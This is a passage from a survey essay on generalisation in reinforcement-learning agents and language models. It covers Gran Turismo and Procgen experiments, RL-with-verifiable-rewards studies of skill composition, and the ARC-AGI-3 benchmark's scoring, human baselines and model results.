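The *Kinetix* agents can observe everything relevant, so they don't need memory. When the context is hidden, an agent can do better by working it out as it acts. For example, a driver can tell that an unfamiliar car is heavy from how slowly it responds to the accelerator. An agent with memory can make similar inferences while its network's weights stay fixed.

Training can teach this behaviour by giving an agent several attempts at the same task and rewarding its total success across them. Suppose a door has four buttons, one of which opens it, and the right button changes from task to task. Over five attempts, an agent that always presses the same button succeeds 1.25 times on average. An agent that tries an untested button after each failure, then repeats whichever works, succeeds 3.5 times on average. Training on many such tasks can teach the agent to search for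 the right button, because it can't memorise one that keeps changing.

DeepMind's AdA (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023) applies this idea on a much larger scale. It trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, with memory that lasted across attempts and a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its ability. Matthews and colleagues note that agents in this line of research train on generated levels and are then tested on held-out levels designed by people. DeepMind reported that AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people do. AdA's test is adaptive because the agent can use several attempts, unlike the zero-shot test in *Kinetix*.

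*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) studies adaptation within a single run, using the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The method, SPARC, trains two policies together. An expert policy receives the car's true properties, such as its mass and wheel size, and condenses them into a list of numbers, z. A second policy receives only what a driver could know, including its last 50 observations and actions. It uses these to produce its own list, ẑ, and training reduces the average of (z − ẑ)². Only the second policy drives in the test, so the car's true properties aren't needed.

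The researchers ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their properties were, trained the agent on the most typical 80% and held out the rest. The table shows results for the held-out cars. The first number is the agent's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better, and a car that failed to finish counts as 2. The second is the percentage of cars that finished a lap.

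| Information available in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 1.064, 95% | 1.175, 82% | 0.956, 100% |
| Recent history, trained directly | 1.083, 93% | 1.120, 87% | 0.955, 99% |
| Recent history, expert trained first | 1.056, 97% | 1.300, 78% | 0.967, 100% |
| Recent history, SPARC | 1.049, 98% | 1.120, 89% | 0.963, 100% |
| True properties of the car | 1.135, 91% | 1.118, 90% | 1.135, 85% |

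Grooten and colleagues describe SPARC as the fastest on two of the three tracks among methods without access to the car's properties. But on the Nürburgring, its lead over the agent trained directly on recent history is only 0.0005, far smaller than the uncertainty from using three random seeds. On the rallycross track, even the agent without memory was slightly faster than SPARC. SPARC's clearest advantage is that it finished with more of the unusual cars overall.

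The agent that received the car's true properties was the fastest on all three tracks when the car was of a familiar kind, but the slowest on two of the tracks when the car was unusual. Perhaps it had learned to rely on values that it could not use correctly outside the training range. If so, observing how the car responds is more useful outside that range than knowing its exact properties.

### Variety inside a world model

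All of these methods need a simulator that can produce new levels. If researchers have only recordings, they can train a world model on them and let the agent practise inside it. Güzel and colleagues combined this idea with PLR and tested the result on seven Procgen games.

For each game, they recorded 1 million steps on 200 levels, using a mixture of skilled, mediocre and random play. They trained a world model to generate the next screen from the previous four screens and actions, and a second network to predict rewards and the end of an episode. They then froze both networks. The agent practises by starting from a recorded screen and playing inside the world model for 5 to 22 steps. Half the time the starting point and length are random, and half the time PLR replays starting points and lengths that led to better results than the agent had predicted.

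The table gives average returns on levels outside the original 200. The first column of results shows the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings.

| Game | Best without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
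| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Random practice in the world model was barely better than learning directly from the recordings, so most of the gain came from choosing what to practise. The result is more favourable to PLR than those in *Kinetix* and the navigation task, even though the score is closely related to positive value loss. This suggests that choosing with an imperfect estimate can still be better than choosing at random.

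The returns are low. If Güzel and colleagues used the easy setting, their return of 5.41 in Maze is barely above the 5 that an agent gets without seeing the screen. Every imagined episode starts from a recorded screen, so the world model varies what happens next more than it creates new kinds of level.

### More tasks or more recordings

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of varied training from the effect of more data. The researchers trained teams of agents on recordings from four environments, including a warehouse where robots fetch shelves and a battle between two teams. A task is one version of an environment, such as a warehouse with a particular layout and number of robots. The study used 28 tasks for training and 34 others for testing, with no further learning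 during the test.

Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average test return by 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the battle game, 2.9 in a grid puzzle and 1.3 in a foraging game. The researchers report the average of these ratios, a 3.2-fold improvement. Agents trained on a single task did badly on the others, so these ratios don't show that the final agents played well.

In the warehouse, the researchers also kept the set of tasks fixed and added more recordings of each. Returns on the training tasks rose, but those on the test tasks levelled off. When the researchers added tasks instead, training returns gradually fell and test returns rose. Larger networks improved both training and test returns, which suggests that the original network had too little capacity for so many tasks.

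### Unseen 3D games

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether training in varied environments carries over to a different game. SIMA 2 is a version of the language model Gemini that sees the screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, first by imitating recordings of people and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that could be checked automatically.

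In these training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. The team then tested it on two games kept out of training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks in fighting, mining and crafting, each in 15 random settings. The human comparison group had general gaming experience but had never played either game, and received written instructions on the rules and controls.

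The team reports robust generalisation to unseen environments, but neither ASKA nor Minecraft is wholly unfamiliar. ASKA and the training games share activities such as gathering wood and using menus, and Gemini's pretraining data probably includes a great deal about Minecraft. The team chose ASKA partly because it only became available in June 2024, which made it less likely to be familiar to Gemini.

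SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game, with other Gemini models proposing tasks and scoring its attempts. This practice makes it more useful, but any resulting improvement counts as the result of an adaptive test.

### The coverage objection

Critics can object that wide training makes out-of-distribution tests in-distribution. If training covers almost everything, success in a test may show only that the agent already practised something very similar. The *Kinetix* results are open to this objection, because Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made puzzles lie within the range of the random generator.

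However, a puzzle can lie within that range without the agent having practised it. If a puzzle has 20 settings with 10 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ versions of it. Even an agent that saw a new version at each of its 5 billion steps would see only one in 20 billion. It still has to generalise from the puzzles it has seen, although this is much closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. The objection is therefore a good reason not to describe such results as extrapolation, but they are not trivial.

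For someone who wants a reliable robot, coverage is also a legitimate way to get one. Hidaoui and colleagues prove a limit on an agent's regret in a new task:

regret in the new task ≤ ε + 2Ld

Here ε is an upper bound on the agent's regret in every training task, d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L is the most that any policy's return can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 is there because moving to the new task can lower the agent's return by up to Ld and raise the best achievable return by the same amount. If ε = 0.05 and L = 0.5, regret is at most 0.15 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.45 at a distance of 0.4.

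Adding training tasks lowers this limit only if the added tasks are closer to the new task than the existing ones are. The proof also requires that small changes to a task have small effects on returns. Blocking one doorway in a maze can violate this requirement, because a policy that worked perfectly may then never reach the goal. The researchers can't calculate the true distance between tasks, so they approximate it with features they chose by hand, such as the numbers of robots and shelves. Two tasks with similar values for these features may still differ in whatever feature a shortcut depends on.

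A test of extrapolation must use settings clearly outside the training range. Grooten and colleagues varied a single car's power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, then between 50% and 150% in the test. Outside the training range, SPARC finished a lap in 99.9% of cases and the agent without memory in 98.8%, so driving outside the range was not very difficult in this task, and the main benefit of SPARC was a slightly faster lap.

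The researchers also tested the agents after an update had changed the game's physics in ways they did not know. Fewer than 5% of the unusual cars failed to finish when SPARC drove them, compared with about 10% for the agent that received the cars' true properties. Nobody could have added this update to the training range, and a list of the car's properties did not describe it, but an agent that responds to how the car actually moves can still adjust.

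## Combining skills in language models trained by reinforcement

A language model learns many separate skills from text before any reinforcement learning begins. Rewarding it on problems that need several of these skills at once therefore tests compositional generalisation in a model that already has many of the component skills. Researchers disagree about whether the reward teaches the model new combinations or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

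### Rewards from a checker

Much of this training uses *verifiable rewards*, which come from a checking program rather than a second model. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and in programming, it runs the code through tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer with the rest:

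advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The p(1 − p) score that Rutherford and colleagues used to choose training levels is also zero in these two cases.

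### One attempt or many

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems in a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is about 92%. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises to 54%, while pass@128 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

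Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The researchers concluded that the training had made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones.

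A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. To check for this, the researchers read the models' answers to the hardest school-level problems they had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck therefore explains little of the result on these problems, though the sample is small.

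The argument also depends on how large k, the number of attempts, may be. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. Still, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has the skill only in a weak sense.

Making existing abilities more reliable can still produce large gains. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. At first, a model that had learned both methods chose between them at random. Reinforcement taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on longer problems rose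 from 47% to 96%. A model that had learned only to work forwards improved from 57% to 58%.

### From single functions to combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that training a model on problems it can already solve gives it little incentive to learn a new skill. They designed a task that the model could not have learned in advance, using 25 functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", that change a string of letters.

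In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B learned all 25 functions one at a time. The researchers showed it each function's code while it wrote worked answers, kept the correct answers, and trained it to produce them without seeing the code. They then divided the functions into two groups, one for the second stage of training and the other for the tests.

Suppose f removes repeated neighbouring letters, g appends a reversed copy of the string, and h removes vowels. If all three are in the test group, the split works as follows for the input "aab".

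| Problem | Answer | Practised in training? |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) | ab | Yes, in the first stage |
| g(x) | aabbaa | Yes, in the first stage |
| g(f(x)) | abba | No |
| f(g(x)) | aba | No |
| h(g(f(x))) | bb | No |

This is stricter than the verb-and-object split in the Minecraft tasks, where the agent had practised every verb and object in some other pair. Here, the model has never practised f, g or h in any combination, and any combining it practised used only functions from the other group.

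The researchers compared three kinds of second-stage training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test group.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Imitation of the model's own correct answers on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from about 1% to 15%. The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single functions right. If it had failed only because of mistakes on individual functions, it should have solved about 81% of pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, which suggests that it had difficulty combining functions.

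Its errors support this. On problems with three functions, more than half of its answers ignored the combination, often by working out only one function. The model rewarded for pairs never ignored the combination, and most of its mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

The advantage of reinforcement over imitation is harder to interpret. Both methods used the same problems, but they differed in learning rate, batch size and how often the model produced fresh answers, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

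The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can make the target, 99, with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement on single string functions it solved about 20%, and after reinforcement that included pairs of string functions it solved 35%, without any reinforcement on Countdown. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

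The pass@k results help reconcile these findings with the earlier ones. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with five functions, its lead grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Reinforcement had therefore enabled the model to solve problems that the starting model seldom solved even with many attempts.

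Whether this is a new skill depends on the definition. Llama had almost certainly read plenty of code with nested functions, so it didn't have to discover the idea of nesting. It learned to apply that idea to functions it knew only by name, and to do so with functions it had never combined.

### Skills trained apart

*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, separates three kinds of generalisation. *Exploratory* generalisation means solving harder versions of a familiar problem. *Compositional* generalisation means using two separately learned skills in one solution. *Transformative* generalisation means giving up a familiar method for a different kind of solution.

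In the compositional tests, models were trained by reinforcement learning on two skills separately, but never on problems that required both. They often scored above 69% on the individual skills but almost always failed to combine them reliably. In the transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed to combine the skills because training never rewarded them for doing so. Their own model failed in a similar way when they rewarded it only for single functions. But the *OMEGA* problems may also be harder because the solver may have to work out which skills to use, whereas the expression g(f(x)) specifies the functions and their order.

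### Imitation and reinforcement on standard tests

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared training by imitation and training by reinforcement on four established language tests. One was SCAN, the written-command test described earlier. In COGS, models turn sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning, and in GeoQuery and CFQ, they turn questions into database queries. The training examples already contained combinations, and the tests used new or longer ones.

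Reinforcement learning from the start was unstable, so the researchers first trained the models by imitation. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only outputs that were entirely correct. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct outputs.

| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
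| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query structures | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement helped in every case, but most of the gains were small, and they nearly disappeared when the model had ten attempts. On the longer SCAN sequences, reinforcement raised pass@1 from 11.0% to 18.6%, but pass@10 was 23.8% with either method. Fu and Liu conclude that reinforcement mainly made the model more likely to choose a correct output that it could already produce.

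A more detailed reward, which gave separate credit for using the right parts and for arranging them correctly, made little overall difference. On the longer SCAN sequences, Llama trained with this reward included 98% of the required actions and matched 92% of the positions in the correct pattern, but only 23% of its sequences were entirely correct.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two kinds of training, on tasks whose rules or images changed. It concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training by imitation, leads models to memorize, while reinforcement learning (RL) helps them generalize. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this conclusion. It found that a model trained to imitate worked solutions did well on problems of the size it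 had practised but much worse on larger ones, while a model trained by reinforcement coped better with the increase. The conclusion is too simple as a general rule, though, because imitation can also supply the combinations that reinforcement later builds on.

### Three conditions

The studies differ in whether the model already knew the parts, whether training rewarded combinations, and how far the test lay from training.

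| Training | Parts already known? | Combinations rewarded? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Largely | Only those in ordinary problems | Similar kinds of problem | Better with one attempt, worse with many |
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | Yes | No | Combinations of functions | Mostly failed |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | Yes | Yes | Uncombined functions, deeper nesting | Large gains |
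| *OMEGA*, separate skills | Learned during reinforcement | No | Both skills in one problem | Mostly failed |
| Fu and Liu | Yes | Yes | New and longer combinations | Mostly small gains |

Much of the disagreement between *OMEGA* and the study of string functions comes from whether training rewarded combining skills. It also matters whether the model already knows the individual skills, as the failed transfer to Countdown showed. The distance between the new task and the training tasks matters because learning to combine familiar steps doesn't teach a model steps or methods it hasn't seen.

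He and colleagues tested how important it is to reward combinations directly. They used operations on data structures, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list. One version of a model practised single operations, while another practised sequences in which each operation acted on the result of the previous one. Both received the same number of training updates and a reward only for the correct final answer.

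Training on sequences usually improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations transferred poorly to sequences. The difference was greatest in a task that required working on separate branches and then merging the results. All versions of the model were almost perfect on the task's single steps, yet the version trained on single steps fell to near-zero accuracy on the full task as the input grew. The version trained on full tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply. Lack of practice can't explain the failure of the version trained on single steps, because it had already mastered those steps, even though a sequence gives a model more practice per problem than a single operation does.

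The researchers also derived a limit on how often a model can fail a sequence:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, and C measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise within a sequence. In a sequence of ten operations, C is at least 10, so with ε = 1% and the best possible coverage, the chance of failure is at most 10%. But if a particular situation arises once in every sequence and makes up only 0.1% of the training, C is at least 1,000, and at the same error rate the formula no longer limits the chance of failure. Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier because every sequence begins with a single operation. If a mistake there always ruins the final answer, a model that usually completes sequences must usually get that first operation right.

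Two other studies found that training on combinations of skills can help models with more complex ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Reinforcement on these pairs, rather than on the original problems, raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown to separate the effects of length and structure. Their models generalised to expressions with more numbers and to unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on those nested to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

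### When rewarding combinations fails

Rewarding a model for combining skills doesn't always work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used reinforcement to train their arithmetic model on chains of three to five problems, each using the answer to the one before. This helped substantially if the earlier imitation training had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The researchers describe this as "in tension" with the results on string functions.

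The two results may differ because reinforcement can improve a model only if it sometimes answers correctly. The string model started at about 5% accuracy on three functions. If it did at least as well on pairs, more than half of its groups of 16 answers would have contained a correct one. Reinforcement for the arithmetic model began with chains of three to five. If that model solved only one in 1,000, about 99% of its groups of eight answers would have contained no correct one. Starting reinforcement on chains of two would test this explanation.

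Ma and Anand (2026) report a similar failure in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models were given examples of a grid before and after a change and had to write a program that made the change, drawing on a set of 119 basic operations. Models trained by imitation only on single operations still solved no problems that required two operations after reinforcement learning.

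Training a model to imitate two-step programs helped only when no single operation could produce the same result. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn that example without combining operations, which is another kind of shortcut. With 64 attempts, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of two-step problems after training on examples that needed two steps, but 0.6% after training on examples that could be reduced to one.

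Reinforcement learning did not extend these models' abilities to three or four steps, in contrast to the results on string functions. But the string problems specify which functions to apply, while in the grid problems the model must search for them among up to 14,161 ordered pairs, and far more sequences of three. The grid results warrant more caution because the study has so far appeared only as a workshop poster, without the full paper or code.

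### Agents that combine services

The same issue arises for agents that use software. In a small trial by He and colleagues, training on requests that needed one tool call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several calls worked well for both.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea on a larger scale in *CompoWorld*. They used coding agents to build 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. A typical task combines five services and requires the agent to carry information between them. For example, the agent might have to find overdue tickets in a database, look up the required response in a manual and email the customers.

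The researchers trained a Qwen model on 3,000 successful runs by another model, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. Each task had several requirements, and the ones the agent seldom met counted more toward the reward. For example, all eight attempts at a task might update a record while only two also send the required notification. An attempt that only updates the record then earns about 0.01, instead of the 0.5 it would earn if both requirements counted equally. An attempt that does both earns 1.

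The trained agent improved on all eight outside tests, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Its largest gain was 22 points on AutomationBench, whose business tasks span several applications and resemble the training tasks. It gained only 1.6 points on a test of personalised, long-term assistance. The table shows what each stage contributed on four of the tests.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
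|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 10.3 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
| DeepPlanning | 26.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| SkillsBench | 32.5 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
| τ³-Banking | 10.7 | 17.9 | 16.5 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement added an average of only 1.2 points across the eight tests, so the results are better evidence for the value of composed tasks than for the value of reinforcement.

To isolate the effect of combining services, the researchers used imitation alone to train one agent on 1,000 runs that each used a single service and another on 1,000 runs that each combined several. The first agent scored 12.8% on AutomationBench and the second scored 33.3%. Combined tasks are also more complex, so the second agent may have scored higher simply because each run contained more to learn from.

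DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which supplied the runs the agent imitated, scored 36.3% on AutomationBench, only slightly above the agent. The agent may have learned to combine services largely from this stronger model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model could enable a model to solve a wider range of problems, even where reinforcement did not.

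## Unfamiliar games without instructions

A player who starts an unfamiliar game without instructions has to find out what each button does and what counts as winning. By contrast, the expression g(f(x)) specifies which functions a model should apply, and a request to email customers specifies what an agent should produce. In some of the earlier tests, such as SIMA 2's in Minecraft, the model may already have read about the game.

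The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests and prize competitions, designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove such head starts. The foundation launched the test on 25 March 2026 and promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

### How the games work

The test consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last action, although each game uses only some of these controls. Nothing changes between the player's turns, so quick reactions don't help. A language model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win, and explaining how to reply.

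In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to notice both effects, then realise that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers assumed players would know only very basic things, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall or bounce. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". People therefore can't use some of the visual knowledge that helped them in Dubey and colleagues' platform game, but they can still assume that distinct objects are worth investigating.

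Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that random play may occasionally complete. In a game called ls20, the chance of this is 1 in 355, whereas the general limit for a level is 1 in 10,000. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so they test whether the player can combine skills it learned only minutes before.

The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. To check this, they asked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

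### Private games unlike the public ones

Researchers can study 25 of the games freely. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so the foundation describes them as out of distribution relative to the public set.

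This design responds to a problem with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier tests in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Their private puzzles were new but resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the successful solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly linked the numbers in a grid to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

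### How the score works

The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it uses. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. For each completed level, let h be the human baseline and a the agent's number of actions. Then

level score = min[1.15, (h / a)²]

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level scores (1/2)², or 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that doesn't complete the level scores zero.

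Later levels count for more. If sᵢ is the score on level i, then a game with n levels has the score

game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

An agent that completes the first three of five levels with human efficiency earns (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. The foundation's examples use five levels, but in a game with six, the same three levels would earn 6/21, or 29%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so doing very well on the first three of five levels can't raise the score above 40%. The overall result is the average score over all games.

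The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula caps h / a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* confirms that the maximum is 1.15, or 115%, as in the formula above.

To limit the cost of testing, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on the score negligible, because finishing so slowly would earn at most 4% for that level. But a stopped agent never reaches the later levels, which it might have completed more efficiently.

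### What human level means

The foundation originally took h from the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution. A single lucky player could therefore set a baseline that others had little chance of matching.

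At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one still couldn't reach 100% overall. The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the median on every level, but the new formula is slightly more lenient. In a game with five levels, an agent could earn 1.15 on each of the first four and 0.7 on the last:

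(1.15 × 10 + 0.7 × 5) / 15 = 1

It would score 100% even though it used about 20% more actions than the baseline on the final level.

The baseline is the median among only the people who completed the level. When two players are in the middle, the foundation uses the slower one. In the public game sp80, only 2 of 12 people finished the last level, so the baseline is the slower result of those two. On levels like this, the baseline represents much better performance than a typical person achieved.

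People can solve 100% of the games because the foundation considered only those that at least two people had completed. It tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, who each had one attempt at a game and were prompted to stop after about 20 minutes. In the public set, all 10 players completed one game, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Across all 25 games in the set, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

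### Results at release

Before the launch, the foundation ran a month-long competition in 2025 with three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to train an image-processing network to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. It and the runner-up, which scored 6.71%, both searched widely for a winning sequence. These scores come from a few preview games, so they aren't directly comparable with later results.

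On the semi-private games at release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent that matches human efficiency on the first level of a six-level game but completes no other level scores 4.8% on that game, so averages this low mean the models barely got past the tutorial levels, if they completed them at all.

### Three patterns of error

Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their recorded games, along with the models' written reasoning, to find out why. Researchers wrote a correct strategy for each level, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

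The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out how it helped. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth action that it could rotate the container and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as a version of Breakout. In other games, the models' reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and CoinRun. The similarity was usually superficial, but the models used many actions to test rules from the wrong game.

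In the third pattern, a model completed a level but had an incorrect explanation for its success. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing objects. The model developed its mistake into a new rule, that clicking each target would fill it, and made no further progress. It scored 2.04% for the game, which has seven levels. Perfect play on the first level alone would have earned 3.6%.

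Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a theory quickly, even if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered a wider range of theories, sometimes including the right one, but often failed to act on it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 recognised that objects moved as mirror images, then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize gives examples of each pattern but doesn't count them, so they are good evidence of how the models can fail but weaker evidence of how often. The evidence about GPT-5.5 also comes from a different setup than the standard test. The model didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that encouraged it to explain its decisions.

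### What the harness keeps

The harness may also have caused some of the models' mistakes. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness had kept the model from remembering what it learned.

They identified two causes. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit fits at most about 42 screens.

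OpenAI tested the model with two settings used in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its oldest part. With these settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

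The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in the official test. But Opus 5's score is from the semi-private games, which are harder. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model was better.

Memory loss could explain some of the errors in the earlier analysis, such as a model returning to ideas it had already considered. It explains the failure in ka59 less well, because the model carried its wrong idea from one level to the next.

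### Help from a hand-built harness

The foundation kept its harness simple because if programmers can build a strategy for the games into it, the score partly measures the programmers' intelligence. In the extreme case, a harness that replays recorded human solutions scores 100% on the public games.

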